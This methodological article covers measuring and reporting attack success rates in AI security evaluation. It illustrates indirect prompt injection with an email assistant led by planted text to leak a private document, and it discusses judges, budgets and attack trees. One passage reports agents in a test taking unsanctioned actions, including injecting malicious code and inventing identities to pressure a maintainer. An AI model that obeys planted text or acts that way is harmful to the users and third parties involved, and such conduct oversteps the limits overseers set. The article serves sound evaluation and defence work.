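# Reporting hypothetical and measured results in AI security evaluation

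## What attack success and compliance figures are, and how they can arise

AI security evaluation tests how an AI system behaves when someone tries to make it misbehave. The system may be a language model that only answers questions, or it may be an agent, which is a model with tools that let it do things like send messages, open files or browse the web. An evaluator plays the attacker by picking a goal that the system's owner would not want anyone to reach and making one or more attempts at it. A judge, which may be a person, a simple rule or another model, then decides whether each attempt succeeded. Evaluators usually report the results as percentages, mainly as an attack success rate or a compliance rate.

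Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define the attack success rate (ASR) as the fraction of attacks that a judge counted as successful in drawing out undesirable behaviour, but point out that the name is misleading because studies mostly count goals. A study that makes fifty tries at each of a hundred harmful requests may well report the share of the hundred requests on which at least one try worked, not the share of the five thousand tries that worked. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), ASR is instead the share of individual attempts that drew a harmful response, and a separate break rate records whether any attempt at a given scenario worked. In areas including cyber misuse and influence operations, individual attempts rarely worked, yet a persistent automated search could still find a working attack in most scenarios. A reader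 who saw only one of those numbers would misjudge the model. ASR is therefore best read as the share of attempts, or of goals, that a judge counts as successes under a stated procedure, and it has no fixed meaning without that procedure.

The compliance rate is how often a system carries out requests it should refuse. It can be measured without an attack, by simply making the requests. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and found that the models complied 21% of the time (17% in full and 4% in part). They scored the content of each response, since a model can say it refuses and then supply the material anyway. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of leading models by the research organisation FAR.AI, treats the baseline compliance rate as the counterpart of ASR with no attack applied.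 It put each request to the model ten times, to imitate a person who keeps asking, and counted the request as compliant if any of the ten answers satisfied its automated judges. Li and colleagues collected one answer per prompt, so the two rates would measure different things even if the prompts were the same.

Here, "compliance" always means carrying out a request that the system should refuse, so a high number is bad. Related work also uses the word for obeying safety rules, in which case a high number is good. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's compliance score as the share of tasks in which it broke none of a set of rules, such as a rule against exposing personal data. The same paper also uses the word in the first sense when it mentions research on "compliance with harmful requests". *SafePred* (2026), which describes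 a safety filter for agents that operate computers, defines its "Policy Compliance Rate" as the share of tasks that obey safety policies.

### An assistant that reads email

A hypothetical email assistant can read and summarise its user's messages, look things up in the user's stored documents and send replies on the user's behalf. An attacker who wants it to send a private document to an outside address emails the user and includes text meant for the assistant. The user need not do anything careless for that text to reach the model, since asking for a summary of the morning's mail would be enough.

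Specialists call this agent hijacking, or indirect prompt injection. A January 2025 *Technical Blog* from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, traces it to an old problem in computer security, the lack of a clear line between trusted instructions and untrusted data. An agent typically receives its developer's instructions and the contents of an email as one combined input. To test for the weakness, CAISI gives an agent an ordinary task and plants a malicious one in the data it will encounter. The hijacking succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task. The assistant in the example is invented, but real models can be hijacked too. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 hijacking attempts on 13 leading models, and every model was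 hijacked at least once.

Measuring how often attacks on the email assistant succeed requires a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, what they know, what they can reach and what resources they have. In this case the attacker wants the document, knows the user's address, and has time to write some messages. They can place text in the inbox but cannot access the user's account or the assistant's settings. Changing any of these conditions can greatly change the figure. In the 2025 experiments, on a model that is now old, the strongest attack already in circulation succeeded 11% of the time. With more work, CAISI and its British counterpart developed new attacks against that same model, and the best of them succeeded 81% of the time.

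The attempt budget is the number of tries the attacker gets at each goal before that goal counts as a failure. An attacker who can send a new message every morning has a larger budget than one the user blocks after the first odd message. A larger budget generally means a higher success rate.

The system, the goals, the attacker, the budget and the definition of success together define the target quantity, which is exactly what a figure is meant to estimate. Statisticians call this the "estimand", and Chouldechova and colleagues explain it with a medical comparison: nobody would judge a new treatment by comparing its two-year survival rate with the old treatment's three-year rate, however large the trial. For the email assistant, the target quantity might be the chance that this version, with its normal settings, sends the private document to an outside address at least once when a stranger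 who knows only the user's address may send an agreed number of messages. Counting an attack as successful once the assistant starts looking for the document would define a different quantity. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026), for example, covers 14,560 runs of an agent under this sort of attack. Full successes made up 5.6% of runs, and full and partial successes together made up 7.6%. A second judge, looking at the same runs, put the combined figure at 12.6%.

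### Four ways a figure can arise

All the percentages so far came from running a system and judging what it did. Many figures have other origins, so it helps to label each one as illustrative, hypothetical, extrapolated or measured. These are working labels, not an established standard. Evaluators sometimes use other words for the same distinctions, and often don't name them at all.

An illustrative figure is a number invented to show how a calculation works, not to describe a real system. For example, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) assumes that each try at a request has a 1% chance of success and that the tries are independent. The chance of at least one success in K tries is then 1 − (1 − 0.01)^K, or about 1% for a single try, 60% for 90 tries and 98% for 400. The paper rightly describes its inputs as "illustrative assumptions, not empirical estimates".

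A hypothetical figure is a claim about a system by someone who has not tested that system. They may reason from its design (structural analysis), borrow from published studies, or ask experts. *CISAF* (2025), a framework for assessing risk in university research computing, is an example of structural analysis from outside AI. An assessor considers how long the path to the attacker's goal is, which techniques might work along it and which protections stand in the way, then looks up a likelihood of success in tables published by NIST, the US standards institute. Since the attacker must cross every boundary on the path, strong isolation at one of them lowers the rating. The result is a word such as "Low" rather than a percentage, and the assessor reaches it by studying the design without mounting the attack. It is easier to overlook that a borrowed figure is hypothetical. If an analyst takes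 a success rate measured on one email assistant and applies it to another, the figure is hypothetical for the second assistant, however careful the original test was.

An extrapolated figure starts from tests of the system in question and extends them by calculation to untested conditions. In CAISI's 2025 experiments, attacks on a set of five malicious tasks succeeded 57% of the time on average, with one try at each task. An analyst with only that number, who treated the tasks as alike and further tries as independent, would calculate a success rate of practically 100% for 25 tries. When CAISI made 25 tries, the average success rate was 80%. The gap probably arose because the tasks were not alike, with the agent resisting some of them far better than the average suggested. Repeated tries help an attacker less on such tasks.

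The 80% is a measured figure, which an evaluator obtains by running the named system under stated conditions and judging its outputs. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports a more recent case, similar to the email assistant. Evaluators ran the Chinese model as an agent in a simulated office with made-up emails, calendar entries and documents, planted attacks in all three, and tried to get it to perform four malicious tasks. From 31 publicly available attacks, they chose the most effective for each combination on one set of cases, then scored it on fresh ones. GLM-5.2 was never hijacked, but that result covers only those 31 attacks and doesn't show that the model is immune to hijacking. Against an automated search that tailored its attacks to each target, it held out for more rounds than other models with downloadable weights, but for fewer than the closed American ones. Barnett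 and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a test can establish that a system has a dangerous capability, but that failing to elicit the capability is weak evidence that it is absent. The same caution applies to a low ASR.

The figure in "the attack succeeds 60% of the time" could come from the textbook calculation above, with an assumed 1% chance and 90 tries. It could also be an analyst's guess from a diagram of the system, a one-try result extrapolated to several tries, or a count of 60 successes in 100 runs. Readers can't tell which from the wording. If anything, the present tense inclines them towards the count, because "succeeds" sounds like something that somebody observed. Labelling the number with how it was obtained, wherever it appears, removes the ambiguity.

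### Why people estimate before they test

Cost is probably the most common reason for using figures that weren't measured, even though measurements are firmer. Timm and colleagues started from 67 known attack techniques, which combine into more than a hundred million distinct attacks, and sampled 1,500 of these. Trying each sampled attack once on all 360 of their harmful requests, against four models, would have taken 2.16 million runs, which they judged prohibitively expensive.

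Sometimes there is nothing to test yet. Barnett and Thiergart note that evaluators can interact directly with an existing model but can only infer what a future one will do from the models they already have. Similarly, a company deciding whether its email assistant should be able to send attachments needs some idea of the risk before the assistant is built, because the decision gets harder to reverse once people rely on the feature.

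Tests can also do damage. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models, with internet access on and some safety filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm. Scientific American reported a separate incident in which a testing error gave one of Meta's models internet access and the model then exploited a vulnerability at another company. Testing the email assistant carries a milder risk, since a successful attack on a live inbox sends out somebody's private document. The obvious remedy is to simulate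 the inbox, as CAISI's tests did, but then somebody has to estimate how closely the simulation resembles a real one.

Finally, evaluators have to decide which attacks to test first. Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI ran every candidate attack on a small set of 40 requests and carried forward only those that did well. An experienced tester had specified 500 of the 1,500 candidates by hand, and the other 1,000 were drawn at random. The team then counted the attacks that worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one area of harm. Against Grok 4.5, 385 of the tester's 500 attacks met this threshold, compared with 63 of the random 1,000. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the counts were 231 and 18. No attack from either group met it against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The tester clearly chose better than chance on the two weaker models, and an evaluator with a small budget would benefit from such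 advice. However, the exercise did not test whether the tester could forecast how often each attack would succeed, which is much harder.

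## How a measured figure is produced and what distorts it

To produce a measured figure, an evaluator chooses a set of goals, specifies the system and its settings, runs the attempts, judges the outputs and combines the verdicts into a percentage. Choices at any of these steps can shift the result by tens of percentage points even when the system's safety has not changed.

### From a set of goals to a percentage

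The goals should be things the system ought to refuse, but test sets often include some that are not. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 supposedly harmful requests that Chu and colleagues had written to match the usage policies of large AI companies. Models had complied with 31% to 52% of them with no attack applied, but some of the requests were not clearly harmful. One was for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten on political activity, Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one clearly broke OpenAI's rules, while seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. Timm and colleagues took more care with half of their 360 requests, having two outside specialists rate whether each one made technical sense and whether it would still be harmful if the asker gave an innocent reason. The specialists still partly disagreed about chemistry and explosives, where the same facts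 often have legitimate uses.

Next, the evaluator has to specify the system being tested. For the email assistant, that means the model version, the developer's instructions, the tools, any filter on outgoing mail, whether the user must approve a message before it goes out, and the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters into the model's choice of words. At a temperature of zero, a model should always give the same answer to the same prompt, but Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) found that this doesn't always hold for commercial models. They sent 20 harmless prompts, ten times each, to two of Anthropic's models at temperature zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave exactly matching answers 98.5% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 58.5%. An evaluator who makes one attempt per goal therefore records only one of the answers the model might give.

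Some attempts produce nothing that a judge can assess, for example because the connection fails or the provider blocks the response. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, warn that automated testing tools routinely record such attempts as failed attacks, which they confirmed in PyRIT, a widely used tool. They argue that this makes systems look safer than they are, because a provider is more likely to block a response when the attack was working. They infer this effect and did not measure it, but counting these attempts separately takes almost no effort.

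Success is easy to judge when it leaves a trace. If the attacker's goal is to get a private document out of the email assistant, a simple rule can check the sent messages for it. Written answers are harder to judge, because a response can sound helpful but contain nothing useful. The judge that Timm and colleagues used gave each response three scores between 0 and 1. A response counted as a success if it scored at least 0.75 for complying with the request, 0.75 for staying on topic, and 0.5 for the share of expected harmful details it contained. All three thresholds are choices, and lower ones would have counted more of the same responses as successes.

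Finally, the evaluator combines the verdicts. When each goal gets at most K attempts, the usual formula is

ASR(K) = (S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₙ) / n

where n is the number of goals, and Sᵢ is 1 if the judge marks at least one response to goal i as a success and 0 otherwise. The number of attempts can differ between goals, as long as none gets more than K, because many evaluators stop at the first success. Stopping early saves money, but it also means that the first judge decides which responses exist. If another researcher later applies a different judge to the saved responses, some goals will have had fewer chances than others.

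### What the percentage estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a team that tests a new attack and an older one on the same system and gets success rates of 0.65 and 0.40. In that test, the judge marked the new attack as successful more often. The team has to generalise from a sample to claim that the new attack would also do better on other requests of the same kind. To call it the better attack, they also have to argue that this success rate is the right thing to care about.

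People therefore want to compare the two target quantities. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for doing so. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the quantities can be meaningfully compared, unlike a two-year and a three-year survival rate. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate is a sound measurement of its own target quantity. For validity, the test requests must represent the requests of interest, and the judge's verdicts must match the definition of success.

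Some published comparisons fail the test of coherence. Huang and colleagues reported that their attack succeeded on 89% of requests against Meta's Llama 2 13B, while an older attack succeeded on 31%. But their attack collected 392 responses to each request, and the older one collected only one. With 392 responses, even a request that rarely works is likely to succeed at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues reran a version of the experiment and found that the single-response success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature.

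They also put Chu and colleagues' 160 requests to the smaller Llama 2 7B without any attack, 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 published attacks had scored 88% on that model with about as many tries. Different judges scored the two results, so they aren't strictly comparable. But they suggest that much of the attack's apparent success came from the number of tries, which is why a baseline should get as many tries as the attack.

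### How far the judge and the budget can move a rate

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, from October 2026, tests this sensitivity. The researchers ran eight attacks on three open models (Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B), using the same 50 harmful requests each time, and applied three judges to the responses. The first, a keyword judge, counts a response as a success if it contains none of the refusal phrases on a list. The second is a classifier trained on human preferences between answers. The third is a larger language model, Qwen3 30B, which follows written instructions to score how specific and convincing an answer is and gives refusals zero.

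| Attack | Keyword judge | Classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive prompts | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Mean of all eight | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

The attack that relies on less widely spoken languages ranked first under the keyword judge and last under the Qwen3 judge. In 31 of the 50 final responses from Vicuna, the model had only translated the request back into English. Such a response gives the attacker nothing, but the keyword judge counts it as a success because it contains no refusal phrase. The judges differ in more than strictness. The classifier gave DeepInception no successes, while the Qwen3 judge gave it 56 out of 150.

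The number and arrangement of tries also affected the success rates. Under the original settings on Vicuna, the rewriting attack ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each and succeeded on 64% of requests, while DeepInception got a single response and succeeded on 32%. When the researchers gave DeepInception five responses and cut rewriting to one search of up to five rounds, DeepInception's success rate rose to 66% and rewriting's fell to 16%. The second comparison is fairer in that both attacks get at most five responses, but rewriting also lost four of its five starting points, so the experiment can't show how much of the change came from the number of responses alone.

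In a further test, the researchers sent each of the 50 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times. The ASR was 100% with the keyword judge, which marked at least one response to each request as a success. It was 50% with the Qwen3 judge and about 42% by one researcher's informal reading. Some responses that passed the keyword judge were incoherent text that happened to include words from the request.

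These models are small, and some are old (Llama 2 and Vicuna date from 2023), so none of the percentages describes a current leading system. The study also had no independent human labels for the main benchmark, and the Qwen3 model used as a judge had helped to steer two of the attacks. The study therefore shows that 96% is far too high a rate for the translation attack if success means useful help, but it cannot establish whether the true rate is close to 2.7%.

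### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

When people have checked a judge's verdicts on some responses, an evaluator can estimate the judge's error rates and correct for them. The correction needs only the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of real successes it marks as successes, and its false-positive rate, which is the share of real failures it marks as successes.

Suppose that each response counts once and that the true success rate is T. The judge's successes then come from two places, the real successes it catches and the real failures it gets wrong:

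observed rate = sensitivity × T + false-positive rate × (1 − T)

Subtracting the false-positive rate from both sides leaves

observed rate − false-positive rate = T × (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

and dividing gives the correction:

T = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models used as judges. The formula works only if the judge's sensitivity exceeds its false-positive rate, because otherwise the judge's verdicts carry no useful signal.

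An example from Chouldechova and colleagues shows why a judge's overall accuracy is not enough to correct a measured rate. Two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge has a sensitivity of 76% and a false-positive rate of 16% on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second. The correction then gives (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.5 for the first and (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5 for the second. An evaluator who knew only the judge's overall accuracy would have reported a difference in safety that did not exist.

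To measure their judge's errors, Timm and colleagues had team members label 600 responses by hand. The judge agreed with these labels on 89% of responses after a second look at the disagreements. It wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of successes. The miss rate ranged from 11.4% in cyber misuse to 33% in biology. With the overall error rates, the observed success rate would be slightly too high when the true rate is below about 9% and too low when it is above. An observed rate of 30% would imply a true rate of about 37%.

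The published error rates should not go into the formula as they stand, because 400 of the 600 responses were chosen to include equal numbers that the judge had flagged and not flagged. In a run where the judge flags far fewer than half of the responses, a larger share of the successes would be among the unflagged ones. The judge would then miss more than 23.6% of successes, and its false-positive rate would be below 2.3%. An evaluator can correct for this by reweighting the sample.

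Other judges do much worse. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared several with human majority votes on 596 responses. A classifier built for the task caught 97.4% of the successful jailbreaks, and 83.5% of the responses it flagged were real successes. Three general-purpose language models were about as precise, with 81% to 94% of their flags correct, but they caught only 6% to 65% of the successes. On those responses, the classifier's count of successes would be about 17% too high, and the weakest language model's count would be less than a tenth of the true number.

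*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) goes further and concludes that judges perform only slightly better than chance on the output of attacks. Its evidence is 6,642 human-labelled responses, all of which an initial judge had already flagged as harmful. That leaves out plain refusals, which any judge gets right, so the near-chance accuracy applies to the hard cases and not to a whole test. People rated 1,437 of the flagged responses as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, which would make nearly four-fifths of the flags false. (The paper prints the two percentages the other way round, but its description of the scores fits the counts.) On one small model, the attack with the highest reported ASR had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flags that were correct. That adjustment removes false successes but does not add back missed ones, so it can only lower a rate.

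### Why most reported successes can be false

False positives distort a measured attack success rate (ASR) most when real successes are rare. Noumi and colleagues consider a judge with 90% sensitivity and a 30% false-positive rate, and suppose that 5% of attacks really succeed. Out of 1,000 attempts, 50 are real successes, and the judge flags 45 of them. It also flags 285 of the 950 failures. The report would show 330 successes, an ASR of 33%, but only 45 of those successes, about 14%, would be real.

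The paper's discussion section describes those error rates as "illustrative, not measured". The paper introduces them, however, as if they were a finding, saying that the default judges in most testing tools perform roughly this way "against modern models". The 14% is calculated correctly from these assumed rates, but it is not evidence of how any actual judge performs.

Even a reasonably accurate judge can report more false successes than real ones when the true success rate is low. In the hand-labelled sample of Timm and colleagues, the judge had a sensitivity of 76.4% and a false-positive rate of 2.3%. Assuming a true success rate of 1%, a judge with those error rates would report about 8 real successes and 23 false ones in 1,000 attempts. Most reported successes are false whenever false-positive rate × (1 − T) exceeds sensitivity × T, where T is the true success rate. For this judge,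 that happens when T is below about 3%, as it should be for a well-defended system.

A second judge can help by rechecking everything the first one flags. In the example from Noumi and colleagues, a second judge with a sensitivity of 85% and a false-positive rate of 10% raises the share of real successes among flagged responses from 14% to 57%. This assumes that the judges make unrelated mistakes. If they come from the same model family, they may well fail on the same responses, in which case the second adds little. *A Coin Flip for Safety* gives some reason to worry about this, because its judges were sometimes almost unanimous and wrong.

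Repeated tries at a goal raise the chance of a false positive. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* illustrates this with a judge that wrongly marks 1% of failed tries as successes, independently each time, and an attacker who gets 50 tries per goal. The measured success rate would then be 39.5% of goals even if every try failed. So the correction above does not apply directly to a rate that counts goals with at least one success. Correcting that rate requires error rates for the whole procedure, so people need to check verdicts on goals as well as on single responses.

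The corrected rate is also uncertain because the judge's error rates are estimates. Lee and colleagues give an interval that allows for this. Suppose that a judge flags 45% of 1,000 responses, and that people have checked it on 100 real successes and 100 real failures, finding a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 30%. The corrected rate is 25%. The sampling error is only about 3 percentage points either way on the raw 45%, but about 13 on the corrected 25%. Most of that 13 comes from having checked only 100 failures, so labelling more failures would narrow the range far more than running more attacks. The correction and its interval are unreliable if the judge makes different mistakes on the new responses than on the checked ones, which is why Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting judge errors separately for each system and each attack.

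### Running the same test again

A second run may give a different rate even if the goals, attack and system are unchanged. Monteuuis and colleagues studied this with four attacks on five open models, using two versions of Llama Guard, a safety classifier, as judges. They calculated the usual rate, based on one verdict per attack prompt, and a stricter one that counts a prompt only if the judge classifies the result as harmful ten times in a row. The stricter rate was 12 to 24 percentage points lower in all 11 combinations they tried. One attack's rate fell from 96% to 80%.

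Most of this came from randomness in the judge. With the judge's temperature at zero, the rates were identical whether it gave one verdict or ten. At temperature 1, the ten-verdict rate for one attack was 32%, compared with 86% at zero. The judge's temperature can affect the measured rate more than the choice of attack does, so a paper that omits it leaves out important information.

The results don't establish Monteuuis and colleagues' conclusion that published rates are systematically inflated, because requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row changes what is being measured. If a judge recognises a harmful response 90% of the time, that response has only a 35% chance of passing ten independent verdicts, so the stricter rule would usually reject a real success. The experiment does show that a rate based on one verdict from a randomised judge is unstable, and that rates from papers with different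 rules can't be compared directly. The order of the attacks stayed the same throughout, so rankings may be more stable than rates. The experiment used open models with relatively weak safety training, and part of its result on random variation between runs rests on only ten prompts, where one changed verdict moves the rate by 10 points.

Other researchers may also fail to reproduce a rate because they can't rebuild the attack exactly. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), which describes a system for turning papers about attacks into working code, examined the six attacks whose reproduced rates differed most from the published ones. Its first versions scored 16.2 points too low on average, and a second pass over the code cut the gap to 7.6 points. The improvement suggests that small mismatches in details such as prompt structure and retry rules contributed to the gap, so a failed reproduction does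 not by itself show that the original figure was wrong.

### Confidence intervals and zero successes

A test covers a limited number of goals, and another set of the same size would give a somewhat different rate by chance. A 95% confidence interval expresses this. It is a range from a method that would capture the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. Timm and colleagues and Monteuuis and colleagues both use the Wilson interval, which behaves well when a rate is close to 0% or 100%. For an observed rate p from n independent trials, its ends are

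[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95%. The 50% from the Qwen3 judge, which is 25 requests out of 50, has a Wilson interval of roughly 37% to 63%.

Whether chance could explain the difference between 0.65 and 0.40 depends on the sample size. With 20 goals per attack, the confidence intervals are about 43% to 82% and 22% to 61%, which overlap substantially. With 200 goals, they narrow to about 58% to 71% and 33% to 47%, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation. A larger sample does not correct for a biased judge or an unequal number of tries, so with either problem it gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

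The formula assumes that the trials are independent, but repeated runs of the same prompt are not. Monteuuis and colleagues calculate their intervals as if 1,000 prompts with five runs each were 5,000 separate trials. For a rate of 50%, that gives a margin of about 1.4 percentage points either way. If the five runs of each prompt always gave the same result, the test would be only as informative as 1,000 trials, and the margin would be about 3.1 points. The correct margin is between these two figures and depends on how closely the runs agree.

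The true success rate can be above zero even when a test records no successes. Suppose testers try 60 separate hijacking goals on the email assistant and all of them fail. If the true rate were p, the chance of 60 failures in a row would be (1 − p)^60. This equals 5% when p is 4.9%, so any higher true rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. After n trials with no successes, the upper limit is about 3/n, which here is 3/60, or 5%. The Wilson interval gives a slightly higher limit of 6% because it splits the 5% risk of error between its two ends. When Timm and colleagues checked their judge on 19 harmless biology responses, it made no false positives, but the interval for its false-positive rate still extended to 16.8%.

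To get the limit down to 1%, the testers would need to try about 300 goals without a single attack succeeding. Even then, a low rate against a fixed set of attacks puts no upper limit on how often an attacker who adapts to the system could succeed.

Some evaluators use a bootstrap interval instead. A computer draws outcomes at random from the recorded results, putting each one back before the next draw, until it has a new list as long as the original. It calculates the rate for that list, repeats this thousands of times, and takes the range covering the middle 95% of the rates. The method is useful for complicated statistics, but it fails when the original list has no successes, because every new list also has none and the interval runs from 0% to 0%.

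The bootstrap needs only a list of outcomes. If someone typed 12 ones and 48 zeros into a file without ever querying the email assistant, the software would still return a rate of 20% with an interval of roughly 10% to 30%. Any other interval calculated from counts has the same limitation. Evidence that somebody queried the system has to come from other records, such as dated logs and saved responses.

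## Estimating success from the design of the system

An analyst who cannot run a system can still estimate an attack's chance of success by structural analysis. The analyst divides the attack into the steps it must pass, assigns each step a probability, and combines the probabilities into one hypothetical figure.

### From a diagram to a probability

The analyst starts by diagramming how data moves through the system and what the system is allowed to do. For the email assistant, the diagram shows strangers' text entering the inbox, the model reading it together with the user's request, the model's access to the stored documents, and the send function through which any data leaves. An attack on the private document has to get through this whole path. The analyst lists every point where the attack could fail and treats each one as a step.

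Security specialists often arrange the steps in an attack tree, a kind of diagram that Bruce Schneier described in 1999. The attacker's goal is at the top, and the branches below it are ways of reaching it. An "and" joins steps that must all succeed, while an "or" joins alternative routes, any one of which is enough. For n steps that must all succeed, the chance of a successful attack is

P(attack) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ | S₁) × … × P(Sₙ | S₁, …, Sₙ₋₁)

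The vertical bar means "given that", so P(S₂ | S₁) is the chance of passing step 2 for an attack that has already passed step 1. For k alternative routes with success probabilities P₁ to Pₖ, the chance that at least one works is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) × … × (1 − Pₖ)

This assumes that the attacker can try every route and that the routes succeed or fail independently. If trying one route would expose the attacker and close off the rest, the overall chance of success is just the chance for the route the attacker picks.

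Suppose a stranger sends the email assistant one message containing planted text. The attack has three steps, and the values here are illustrative.

| Step | Central value | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant retrieves the planted text | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| The model follows it | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| No safeguard blocks the resulting email | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| All three | 6% | 0.3% | about 34% |

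The central estimate is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.06, or 6%. Only a test of the assistant could show whether this is close to the truth, but some kinds of error in the calculation would be visible without one.

The most likely mistake is to forget that the probabilities are conditional. The 0.4 has to be the chance that an email gets past the safeguards when the model has already followed the planted text. Suppose that half of all attack messages are crude and half are well disguised. The model follows 10% of the crude messages it retrieves, and the safeguards miss 10% of the resulting emails. For the disguised messages, the rates are 50% and 70%. The averages are 0.3 and 0.4, as in the table, but most of the messages the model follows are disguised, and the resulting emails are more likely to get past the safeguards. The chance of passing both steps is therefore 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7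 = 0.18, not the 0.12 given by multiplying the averages, and the whole attack succeeds 9% of the time. Dependence can also lower the success rate, if the safeguards are best at catching the emails that result from the messages the model follows most often.

The formula for alternative routes has a similar problem when the routes share steps. Suppose that the attacker can also put the text in a shared document, which the assistant has a 0.4 chance of looking up. On its own, the document route succeeds 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 4.8% of the time, and the formula gives 10.5% for email and document together. That is too high if the model and safeguards, which both routes share, would respond in the same way wherever the text came from. The second route then only raises the chance that the text is retrieved, to 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7, and the total is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 8.4%. *A Methodology for Quantitative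 AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) recommends working out shared steps directly instead of combining the totals for each route.

An analyst who never thought of the shared document would have stayed at 6%. Leaving out a route can only make an estimate too low, since an extra route never lowers the attacker's chance of success. The usual remedy is a "leak" term, an allowance for routes that nobody listed. Murray and colleagues acknowledge its importance but set it to zero for simplicity. They seem to have had no good alternative, because analysts have no evidence about how much the routes they overlooked would add.

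### Ranges and simulation

The low total in the table is the product of the three lowest values, and the high total, more than 100 times larger, is the product of the three highest. The attack therefore succeeds 34% of the time only if the analyst was too optimistic about every step by as much as the ranges allow. If each true value had a 5% chance of lying above its range, and the errors were unrelated, all three would do so about once in 8,000 cases. Reporting 0.3% to 34% as an ordinary 90% range therefore overstates the uncertainty.

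Monte Carlo simulation deals with this by drawing a random value from each range, multiplying the three, and repeating this thousands of times. If every value in a range is equally likely and the draws are independent, the middle 90% of results for the email assistant runs from about 1.5% to 19%. The average is 8% rather than 6% because the midpoints of the ranges are higher than the central values.

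The narrower range depends on the analyst's errors being unrelated, which they may not be. Someone who underrates attackers in general will probably set all three values too low. If the three errors were perfectly correlated, the middle 90% would run from about 0.6% to 30%, which undoes most of the narrowing. Shared errors affect how much to trust the central estimate, while dependence between the steps changes the estimate itself, as it did with the crude and disguised messages.

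Even a wide range can show what to test first. The highest estimate of how often the model follows planted text is twelve times the lowest, compared with less than four times for the other steps. If a small test found that the model follows such text 30% of the time, the overall range would narrow to between 1.8% and about 17%. Even an exact figure for the outgoing mail filter would narrow it less.

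### Where the step probabilities come from

Some steps need no estimate. If the assistant automatically reads every incoming message, the chance of retrieval is 1, and if it has no permission to send mail, the chance that it sends an email is 0. The analyst can estimate the other steps from historical records, tests of similar systems or expert judgement.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, looked for historical success rates for the steps of ordinary cyberattacks and found few. Attackers publish little, and what they do publish is mostly about their successes. Victims can report only the attacks they notice, and often prefer not to report even those. Published values for supposedly the same statistic also varied widely between sources.

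Without records, some researchers assume a value. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, openly did this in a simulation, then tested real models. Their simulated agent obeys planted text with a probability set by a fixed formula. The probability rises with the strength of the attack and falls by a set amount when the developer's instructions include a warning. In the simulation, the warning cut the success rate of one kind of attack from 63% to 29%. In tests of two small open models, a similar warning lowered the obedience rate from 67% to 65% in one and from 86% to 55% in the other. The simulated and measured rates are not strictly comparable, but a single assumed effect could not have been right for both models.

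The researchers also made a more important assumption, that defences inside the model wear down as the attacker keeps trying. In the simulation, every such defence ended up with an attack success rate of 100%. That figure is a consequence of the assumption, which the paper's own measurements of the larger real model, equipped with a detector, contradicted.

### SaferAI's estimates for AI-assisted cybercrime

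When there is no data, people usually rely on expert judgement, and the research organisation SaferAI has made one of the first systematic attempts to use it for AI risk. Its two papers of December 2025, the methodology and the cyber study already mentioned, concern attacks that people carry out with the help of AI, not attacks on AI systems, but their method of building a probability from steps would work equally well for the email assistant.

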